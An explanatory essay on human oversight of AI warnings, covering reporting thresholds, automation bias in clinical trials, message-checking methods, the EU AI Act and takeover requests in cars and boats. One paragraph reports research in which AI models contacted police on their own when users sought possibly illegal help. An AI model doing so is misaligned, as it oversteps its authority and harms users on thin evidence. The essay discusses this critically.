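One argument for a lower threshold is that a needless police inquiry is usually a far smaller harm than deaths like the eight in Tumbler Ridge. Another is that the company sees only part of the evidence. If it waits until the conversations alone prove an imminent threat, it may withhold information that would have filled gaps in what police already knew.

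The case for a higher threshold is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company reviews 10,000 violent conversations a year, each from a different user, and that five of those users will attack someone.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People referred to police | 1,000 | 50 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 1 |
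| Other people among them | 996 | 49 |

With the lower threshold, the police hear about three more attackers, but also about 947 more people who were not going to attack anyone. That is about 316 mistaken referrals for each extra attacker. If the police prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about, the number rises to more than 3,000 for each attack prevented. Many of the people wrongly referred will be teenagers, novelists, or people in distress who had nobody else to talk to. Some users may stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot, which would also remove the chance to point them to help.

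Whether 3,000 referrals are too many depends on what the police do with them. If an officer spends ten minutes checking each name against existing records, the checks take about 500 hours, which most services would accept to prevent a killing. Sending armed officers to 3,000 homes at night would be indefensible and might well get somebody killed.

A single threshold therefore seems like a mistake. A company could consult a specialist team at a fairly low level of concern, on the understanding that the team would check records first, and call emergency services only when violence seems imminent. A former dispatcher writing for Police1 proposes a similar arrangement for users at risk of suicide. The chatbot would offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would get a short summary and decide whether to call 911. The counsellor can ask questions and hear hesitation, which would lead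 to far fewer police visits over misread jokes and song lyrics.

The same article explains why the chatbot shouldn't call 911 itself. The chatbot often has no reliable address for the user, so it may not know which local 911 centre to contact, and the centre may have no number to ring back. If centres ever accept warnings from AI systems, the former dispatcher wants a standard message with compulsory fields for the source, time, location, confidence and contact details. Supervisors would see it on a screen and decide whether to treat it as an emergency call.

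O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* describes cases from Anthropic's alignment research in which AI models tried to contact the police, without being asked, when users wanted help with something that might be illegal. Such a model would be setting its own threshold for reporting, with even less information about the person than a reviewer has. A company that wants warnings from its models should route those warnings to trained staff, set a deadline for a decision, and give a second person the power to overrule a refusal.

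The threshold for reporting incidents like the Medicare access should be much lower than the threshold for reporting users, because reporting them doesn't involve accusing a private person, and a false alarm would mainly waste some work and embarrass the company. But even an early notice still has to reach somebody. Officials in Philadelphia did not explain why the false tip went to spam, so a true warning sent through the same form might have ended up there too. A company should get a named contact in advance and keep calling until someone there accepts the report.

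## How the operator checks the message

An operator who receives a warning still has to decide how much of it to believe. Her check can fail in two ways. She may believe a wrong statement, such as "no allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, or she may not notice that a fact is missing, as when the summary doesn't mention allergies at all.

A missing fact is much harder to catch than a wrong statement, because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look for it. Suppose a patient's allergy is recorded in one of the 300 entries in the patient's file. If the message says "no allergies" and the operator doubts it, she can search the file for the word and have her answer in seconds. If the message doesn't mention allergies and the question never occurs to her, she will find the allergy only by reading the file, which takes 15 minutes at three seconds an entry.

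Both failures can come from automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on this bias from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained it as a problem of attention. People have limited attention, and they tend to give less of it to work that a machine seems to have done already.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

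Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this with a language model in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half got the unaltered versions.

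Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the damage because only half the cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

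The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover, which could matter in a trial this small. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a working system should produce. That might have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be in a hospital, in which case the trial understates the problem.

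An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
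| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. A real tool might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

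Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The doctors may have accepted more wrong predictions than that definition counts, but they clearly did much better than the radiologists.

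*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports evidence from a real handoff, in which a chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw patients. Software could not distinguish the notes of specialists who had this material from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying the AI. But the test was designed to find systematic differences across many notes, so it would probably miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a false statement.

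All the participants in these studies were doctors, and most had time to think. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors in conditions closer to a 911 call, with a voice-based AI system making suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. It too found signs of overreliance. The Copenhagen dispatchers trusted their alerts too little, but most of those alerts were false. A modern language model is usually right and always fluent, so operators who read its summaries seem more likely to trust it too much than too little.

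### What each kind of check can find

The methods below catch different failures, and some of them can't expose a missing fact at all.

| Check | Wrong statement | Missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link from each sentence to its source | Found, if the source is right | Not found |
| Operator forms a view first | Sometimes found, if the two views differ | Found, if she expected it |
| Read-back | Only mistakes in receiving the message | Not found |
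| Second reader with the records | Often found | Found, given enough time |
| Second model | Found, unless it makes the same mistake | Found, if it reads the records |
| Random audit | Found, but usually too late for that message | Found, equally late |

Some of the most detailed evidence is about source links. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each without help. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

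The links gave the doctors useful information. The AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time when they found no supporting source. The links caused problems when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

| Cases where doctor and AI differed | A source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
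| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, doctor wrong: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source appeared to back the AI's mistake, but in only two of the 25 where none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supporting sources at random, so doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely both to see support for it and to switch. Still, a link doesn't protect a reader who misjudges what the source shows.

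Hazard messages should often be easier to check than medical answers. If a message gives the upstream gauge as 3.10 m, the operator can check that in seconds by following a link to the exact log line. A forecast such as "the river will probably come over the bank" is harder to check, because the operator has to judge whether the readings justify it. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for the source. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

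Links can also help the operator spot omissions if the software lists the records that no sentence cites. In the campsite handoff, if the report left out the man who can't walk, the line about him in the officer's note would appear on the list. A long file would produce a long list, so entries about allergies, faults or missing people should come first. This is only a design suggestion, but it would give the operator an on-screen prompt.

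### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

An operator who forms her own view before reading the AI's conclusion can compare the two. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways of combining the opinions of 70 clinicians with an AI's. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Operators can therefore get some benefit from the AI's view even if they see it before forming their own.

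Committing to an answer first also gives little protection. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong. The method may be more useful for catching omissions. A nurse who jots down "allergies, last scan, family told?" before opening a summary will probably notice if one is missing.

Recording the operator's view before showing the AI's also shows how the AI changes people's minds. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A service can't count these changes without a record of the operator's first view. The delay would be too risky for a likely cardiac arrest, but a security analyst or a nurse starting a shift can usually spare ten seconds.

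### Reading a message back to a machine

When a paramedic reads an address back to a dispatcher, the dispatcher compares it with what she meant and may also realise that the address she had was wrong. A machine sender can do only part of this. Ordinary code can compare the operator's words with the message and catch errors such as "3.01 metres" for "3.10 metres". It can also check that the log still shows the value in the message and report any newer reading.

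The software cannot confirm that the log is accurate. If the caller said "alley" and the transcript has "valley", the operator will read back "valley" and the software will confirm it. A read-back also cannot reveal a fact missing from the message, since both sides are comparing the same incomplete text. A matching read-back doesn't prove that the operator understands the message either, because she can repeat "upstream gauge" without knowing which gauge that is.

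Two changes make read-back more useful. The call-taker can instead read the important details back to the caller, who knows where he is. The operator can also state her decision and reason in her own words. If she says, "I'm waiting because the town gauge is steady," the software can alert her that the town gauge has failed. The I-PASS study can't show how much its read-back step contributed.

### Second readers, second models and audits

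A second reader can catch errors that the first one misses, but will catch fewer of them if both lack the same information, as may happen in practice. Suppose each reader catches 60 of every 100 wrong messages. If their mistakes are independent, only 16 messages get past both. But if the records available to them give no sign of the error in 30 of the 100, and each reader independently catches 60 of the other 70, about 31 get past both. A second reader is therefore more useful if they phone the campsite, which may reveal errors the records don't show, than if they read the same screen again.

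The second person also has to check the message independently. A supervisor who sees that a colleague has approved a message may barely read it before approving it too, for the same reason the colleague trusted the software.

Using a second model to check the message costs less than using a second person. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

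The trial did not test the accuracy note and the case ratings separately, so the checking models may account for only part of the benefit. The trial conditions also favored the ratings more than daily use would. A checker's warnings have the same base-rate problem as cardiac arrest alerts: the rarer the errors, the larger the share of false alarms. If a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, about 89% of its warnings will be correct when half the messages are wrong. When only 5% of messages are wrong, about 30% of the warnings will be correct, and operators may learn to ignore them.

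Models used as checkers can also make the same errors as each other. All three would probably accept a reading from a broken gauge if nothing in the records showed the fault. A checker should at least see the original records, and preferably read them separately from the draft, as the TIGER system does.

In a random audit, an auditor compares a random sample of past messages with the full records. Ideally, she lists what each message should have contained before she reads it. She has time to find omissions that the operator could not. The audit comes too late to correct most of those messages, but it gives the service an error rate and shows which kinds of facts the messages leave out.

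As with the New Orleans call audits, a small sample without mistakes can be falsely reassuring. If 2% of messages omit something critical, a sample of 30 will more likely than not contain none of those messages.

### Choosing what to check

Opening a link and reading one log line to check a statement might take five seconds. At that rate, a message with 20 statements takes 100 seconds to check. The duty officer with half an hour to decide about the campsite has time for that, but a call-taker with ten seconds can check only two statements. In the Taiwanese hospitals, the AI draft saved nurses about a minute per patient, so an extra 100-second check would take longer than the time saved.

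So the operator should start with the statements whose falsity would change her decision. For the river message, they might be these:

| Statement | If it is false | Check before deciding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water could arrive at 04:30 at the earliest | There may be no time left to wait | Yes |
| Clearing the campsite takes 75 minutes | The 03:00 deadline is wrong | Yes |
| The town gauge has failed | The river may be steady after all | Yes |
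| A warden will report the depth at 02:50 | Waiting for her gains nothing | Yes |
| The campsite holds 40 people | The officer may need another minibus | No, check while arranging transport |
| A caller saw water near the footbridge | The forecast still stands | No |

Those four checks take 20 seconds. They confirm only that the message matches its sources, so an officer who doubts the forecast itself still has to call the forecaster.

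If she has even less time, she should start with the statements that reassure her. If "the gauge has failed" is false, she may wake 40 campers for nothing, but if "water could arrive at 04:30 at the earliest" is false, people may drown while she waits for the warden. The software can put the links for these statements at the top, but she shouldn't rely on it alone to pick out the statements that matter, because a model that is wrong about the hazard may also choose the wrong ones.

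This method is quick because the operator skips most of the message, but it can't reveal omissions. The operator can help catch those by also asking, "What fact would change my decision, and does the message mention it?" For the campsite, that fact might be that someone there can't walk.

### How many wrong messages get through

The number of wrong messages that operators act on depends on how many the system produces and how many they catch:

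wrong messages let through = messages × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

The error rate for whole messages can be high even if each statement is reliable. If every statement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of 20-statement messages will contain at least one error, though many of those errors won't matter.

The detection rates in the next table are rough values from the medical studies. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept about 65% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The lung pathology trial suggests a detection rate of 90% at best.

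| Messages that are wrong, per 10,000 | Let through at 20% detection | At 65% | At 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 35 | 10 |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 175 | 50 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 700 | 200 |

These rates vary too widely to serve as forecasts for a dispatch centre, so a service has to measure its own, for example by planting known errors in training exercises (never in live messages). It should measure the detection rate for omissions separately, because that rate could be near zero and an overall average could hide it.

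The formula also treats the two rates as independent, and they may not be. Operators who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, but operators relax and their detection rate falls from 65% to 20%. They would then miss 160 wrong messages per 10,000, down only from 175, so nearly all the benefit of the better model would be lost.

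### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems, and point 5(d) covers those that evaluate or classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples.

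| System | Draft classification |
| --- | --- |
| Listens to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge its severity | High-risk |
| Flags life-threatening calls in the queue | High-risk |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords, without evaluating the call | Outside point 5(d) |
| Forecasts disasters, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Covered, but exempt as a preparatory tool |

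The Copenhagen detector closely resembles the first example. A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A plain transcript is not high-risk, even though it may contain a wrong address. A summary headed "possible carbon monoxide poisoning" would seem to evaluate the call, so it would probably count as high-risk. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

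The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which would include most emergency services, must comply by 2 August 2030. For software that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August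 2028.

An operator can be aware of automation bias and still miss an error. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect, but it didn't eliminate it. The 2026 amendment also weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

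*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also raises a legal difficulty. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. The article argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can display a warning about overreliance, but the dispatch centre decides how many calls each operator handles and whether they have five seconds to open a link.

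Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces on camera, before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for emergency calls, where a second reader would often take too long.

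It would be more practical to require emergency services to measure and report how many errors their operators catch. They can establish that number more easily than many other users of AI can, because they often learn later what was really wrong, as the Copenhagen researchers did from the cardiac arrest registry.

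## Handing over when the operator has seconds to act

A driver who gets a takeover request at motorway speed has to act before the car reaches the hazard. She has no time to check the request, whereas a duty officer can phone the forecaster before deciding about a campsite. A driver who misreads the request may also swerve into the next lane and cause a crash, while an officer's misreading of a flood warning doesn't affect the flood itself.

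### Twenty words in ten seconds

Suppose a car gives ten seconds' notice. If the driver needs two seconds to notice the request and three to take the wheel and begin a manoeuvre, she has five left to understand the situation and decide. People read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so

words she can read = (10 − 2 − 3) × 4 = 20.

At four words a second, a driver with five seconds to act can read at most 20 words. She can't watch the road while she reads, and each second she spends deciding leaves time for four fewer words. Speech leaves her eyes free, but at 150 words a minute only about 12 words fit into five seconds.

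Most of the seven fields in the river message have to go, and the rest shrink.

| Field | What is left of it |
| --- | --- |
| Observations | "Motorbike on your left" |
| Inference | "Lane blocked ahead" |
| How sure | Nothing |
| Unknowns | Nothing, unless a sensor the driver needs has failed |
| Actions so far | "The car will start to brake in 10 seconds" |
| Decision needed | "Take the wheel" |
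| Whom to ask | Nothing |

The four phrases total 19 words. They mention the motorbike because the driver's natural response to a blocked lane is to steer around it. They can leave out the probability because she should take the wheel whether the chance of a blocked lane is 70% or 95%. The designers therefore have to deal with uncertainty beforehand, when they set the threshold for the request. The number of seconds has to count down on the display, since she will read it at least two seconds late. A spoken version could drop the sentence about braking and keep the other ten words.

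### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. The car must issue a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) as soon as it detects a failure or an unplanned event that it can't handle. If it can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to be able to stop before that point without the driver's help.

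| Time after the request starts | What happens if the driver doesn't respond |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The request begins |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The request escalates and includes a warning she can feel, such as a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre: it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |

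If the car or its automation has a severe fault, the manoeuvre can begin immediately. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. UNECE also requires that, when the request begins, the car shut off any on-board display the driver is using for something other than driving, though this doesn't stop her from using a phone.

Amendments raised the top speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², for a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

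The ten seconds are therefore useful only if the automation can drive safely for all of them. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in under three seconds. The regulation requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself when a collision is imminent, because no message could bring the driver back in time. Stopping isn't entirely safe, since a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

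### A quick reaction and a slow recovery

Drivers usually touch the controls well within ten seconds. In Bo Zhang's 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, although averages for different conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Takeover time generally means the time until drivers first brake or steer, which they can do before they understand the situation.

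Regaining proper control takes much longer. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Steady steering is only a rough sign of situation awareness, but a driver who can't hold her lane is unlikely to predict what the cars around her will do next. Reaction time is a misleading measure of success under time pressure. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice in 2013, those with five reacted sooner but drove worse.

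These experiments are fairly old, and most of their participants knew they were in a study about automation. A driver who has spent an uneventful hour on the motorway may well do worse.

Taking over a ship is slower still. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment suggesting that operators of highly automated inland vessels need more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. It also cites a survey about merchant ships in which estimates ran to minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls. In another study it cites, remote operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected the outcome.

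### A boat that moves first

Christensen and colleagues designed a system to keep a boat safe during that gap. A fast detector raises an alert when the camera view differs from ordinary scenes. Software then draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths over the open water in the image. A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, selects one of the paths or has the boat hold its position. It also writes up to 15 words each on what the image shows, why that matters and what to do.

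The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears. If the model returns no answer, or one in the wrong format, the boat holds its position. The design follows a 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which requires a predefined fallback, a notice to the operator and a way for her to take control immediately.

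The main test used 40 scenes from a Norwegian harbour, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and an AI image editor added the fires and signs. GPT-5 marked each model's description from 0 to 1, including its own, by comparing it with a human-written answer. Naming the hazard earned half the credit, and explaining its importance and suggesting a sensible action earned a quarter each. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six. Using GPT-5 as the marker may have favoured models from the same company.

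The averages hide a serious weakness in recognising the diver flag, a blue and white flag which means that people may be under the water nearby. Nearly every model did well on fires, but the best score for the diver flag was only 0.62. The models often took it for an ordinary buoy or clutter, though some still recommended slowing down or keeping clear. An operator reading that advice might not realise that the model had missed the divers. Newer models may recognise the flag more reliably.

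Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. For each scene, at least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable and which was best, and the researchers compared each model's majority choice over three attempts with the group's consensus.

| Method | Chose an acceptable path | Chose one of the best | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
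| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 38% | 6 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always go furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

GPT-4.1 described the scenes almost as well as the best model, but its choices scored no better than never moving. The top score, 27 out of 40 scenes, is promising but uncertain. Always going to starboard scored 20, and the 95% ranges overlap (52–80% and 35–65%). The researchers also picked the winner from 21 models and settings using these same scenes, so its score is probably a little too high.

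In a simulation of the ten fires, the winning model's choices left the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the flames after a minute, while staying on course would have brought it about four metres closer. But one scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounts for more than half of that average. After ten seconds, the boat was also slightly closer to the fire than if it had held its position. The simulation leaves out the time the model takes to answer.

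The system then made five runs on the water with a diver flag. The researchers raised each alert by hand, and the model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, took about 30 seconds to respond. The whole sequence worked, but the method assumes the boat starts from rest. At its normal two knots, the boat would travel about 31 metres in those 30 seconds, so a moving boat would need a simpler rule, such as stopping, until the model responds.

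The detector needs more work before anyone relies on it. In a small separate test, it caught all ten artificial hazards but also flagged about 4% of ordinary images. At that rate, checking one image a second would produce about 144 false alerts an hour, against the six or so acceptable under industrial guidance. The false alerts would probably come in bursts because successive images look alike, but an operator with several boats would still soon stop believing them.

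### What the five operators wanted

The runs on the water were also a small study of the operator's screen. None of the five participants had driven a boat remotely, and three had never driven one at all. Each played a captain in charge of ten ferries and went to the controls only after the boat had begun its manoeuvre. All five recognised the hazard to some extent, took over and docked safely. Their complaints are more informative than their success, because the study had only five participants and one scenario.

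Several operators didn't know whether the autopilot was acting or only making a suggestion. They wanted the screen to show at all times who had control. The joystick may not have made this clearer. According to the published formula, the operator's first push counts at half strength and the autopilot's command at full strength. Control then shifts to the operator over a set period. This makes the transition smooth, but an operator pushing left while the autopilot pushes right could easily think the joystick had failed.

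The participants also had to divide their attention between a camera view with the AI's text on one screen and a map on another. Those who watched the camera often missed the boat's predicted path on the map. They asked for the camera view to show the hazard's outline, distance and bearing, as well as the boat's path. They also wanted to know when the system had first detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it.

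Everyone agreed that the AI's text was too long for the moment of action. In one run it came to about 50 words, which would take over 12 seconds to read. A version that fits the 20-word budget might be:

> Diver flag on buoy to starboard. Boat steering left, slowly. Autopilot has control. Move joystick to take over.

The 18-word version leaves out the docks on both sides and the open channel ahead, which the operator can see for herself. Unlike the longer text, it includes who has control.

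### Where remote handoffs go wrong

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. They found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handoffs and emergencies. In this kind of analysis, an unsafe action can be a wrong action, a late one or a failure to act. The pattern reflects where researchers have identified possible failures, which may differ from where accidents happen most often.

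The review describes two kinds of operator who supervise a ship without steering it. A backup operator follows the navigation data and decides whether to step in. A passive operator stands by until the system requests help. The passive operator can supervise more ships, but she has to work out the whole situation after the request arrives, when she has the least time.

Zhang and colleagues also report that stress rises and decisions get worse when the operator's assessment of a situation differs from the system's. Suppose the software has classed a diver's buoy as clutter, but the operator can see the flag. She has to work out which of them is wrong while taking the controls. Displaying the software's classification would at least reveal the disagreement.

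One proposed interface estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This might prevent overload, but a screen that changes with the operator's stress level could also make it harder for her to know exactly where to look in an emergency.

### Warn early, act first or keep the operator informed?

An earlier warning gives the operator more time to recover situation awareness, but the system's predictions are less reliable for more distant hazards. Suppose that 80% of takeover requests are correct at 20 seconds' notice and only 30% at a minute's notice. To cover the same eight real hazards, the system would issue 10 requests at 20 seconds' notice or about 27 at a minute's notice, 19 of them unnecessary. That many unnecessary changes of control would themselves be dangerous, whereas 19 messages reading "possible hazard ahead, watch the road" would only be annoying,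 at least for a while. An uncertain early warning should therefore prepare the operator without giving her control. Roadworks and motorway exits are easier to handle because the system can use a map to predict them early and with fair certainty.

When a hazard will arrive before the operator can react, the system must act first and explain afterwards. Acting first also gives the operator time to understand what is happening, as the boat's fallback does. But the system may have misunderstood something that determines which action is safe. Even holding position was acceptable in only 45% of the harbour scenes, according to the people who judged them. The system should choose actions the operator can easily reverse, and its explanation should start with what the vehicle is doing now.

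An operator who stays informed has much less to catch up on. Staying informed is practical for a captain with one ship, but it gets harder with each ship added. If each ferry needs a six-second look every minute, watching ten ferries takes the whole minute and leaves no time to deal with any of them. Staying informed also doesn't suit drivers of a car whose main appeal is that they may stop paying attention.

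In most vehicles, the system should probably act first in the last few seconds and give the operator early notice of anything predictable. Continuous information makes most sense for limited periods when trouble is likely, such as when entering a harbour or during a storm. The ship study did not test these choices against each other, so this is a judgement based on the timings.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

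An operator might choose to take over even when the automation is coping, for example by steering a ferry through a busy harbour herself instead of leaving it to the autopilot. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study such decisions with an optimal-switching model, which calculates when to switch between two ways of running something if each switch has a cost. In the model, a project can run under an AI system or under a human with AI assistance. The human costs more but can check the work. Each incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely.

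In the model, a takeover is worthwhile only if

expected value under the human − expected value under the AI > handoff fee.

Both values cover everything from now until the end of the project, including staff costs and the risk of incidents. The fee covers the change itself. To see why the fee matters, suppose a collision would cost $100,000, and the risk is 2% an hour under the autopilot and 1% under the operator, whose time costs $100 an hour. Each takeover adds a 0.5% risk of collision while she assesses the situation.

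| | One-hour takeover | 15-minute takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected collision cost avoided | $1,000 | $250 |
| Operator's time | −$100 | −$25 |
| Risk added by the handoff | −$500 | −$500 |
| Net benefit | $400 | −$275 |

Taking over for an hour improves safety, but taking over for only 15 minutes reduces it, even though the operator is safer than the AI system once she has settled in.

In Yan and colleagues' simulations, the best policy depended on the risk and the costs. In projects that started under the AI, the human had control for 0.9% of the time when incidents weakly triggered one another, 46% when this effect was at its baseline and 74% when it was strong. Raising the human's fixed cost from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it cut her share of the time in control from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per project. Quadrupling the handoff fee made changes of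 control less frequent, so whoever started in control tended to keep it.

These percentages depend on the numbers the researchers put into the simulation, so a ferry company can't use them as targets. The model assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly and that her checking makes further ones less likely. The evidence that incidents cluster comes from AI agents doing coding and other computer tasks, not from vehicles. The human in the model works at full ability as soon as she takes control, so the fixed fee has to represent all of the slow recovery that drivers and captains go through.

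The model is also unsuitable for emergencies, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. It sets the rate at which a takeover may happen, not the exact moment. If the project were an eight-hour shift, the average wait at the highest permitted rate would be 15 minutes. An emergency stop or joystick override has to work immediately, regardless of the calculated rate.

Within those limits, the rule can be used to estimate the dollar value of keeping the operator informed. If regular updates cut the added risk of a handoff from 0.5% to 0.2%, the handoff's cost would fall from $500 to $200. The 15-minute takeover would then have a net benefit of $25, not counting the attention the updates take from her other ferries.

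## Testing whether the human and the system do better together

A ferry with a good autopilot and a good captain can still be unsafe if the captain trusts the autopilot at the wrong moments. Testing each separately would not reveal this, so they have to be tested together. The table lists five kinds of test in the order a service would normally use them. The early tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, while the later ones come closer to showing whether fewer people get hurt.

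| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis before use | How one failure could spread through operator and system | How often that would happen |
| Scoring the message alone | Whether the text matches the records | What the operator does after reading it |
| Simulation with real operators | How operators act when the system is right, wrong or silent | Whether they act the same way at work |
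| Silent running beside live work | How accurate the system is on today's cases, and how often it would alert | How operators would respond to it |
| Randomised trial | Whether showing the output changes results in this service | Why it did or didn't, and what rare failures do |

### Tracing one recommendation through a control tower

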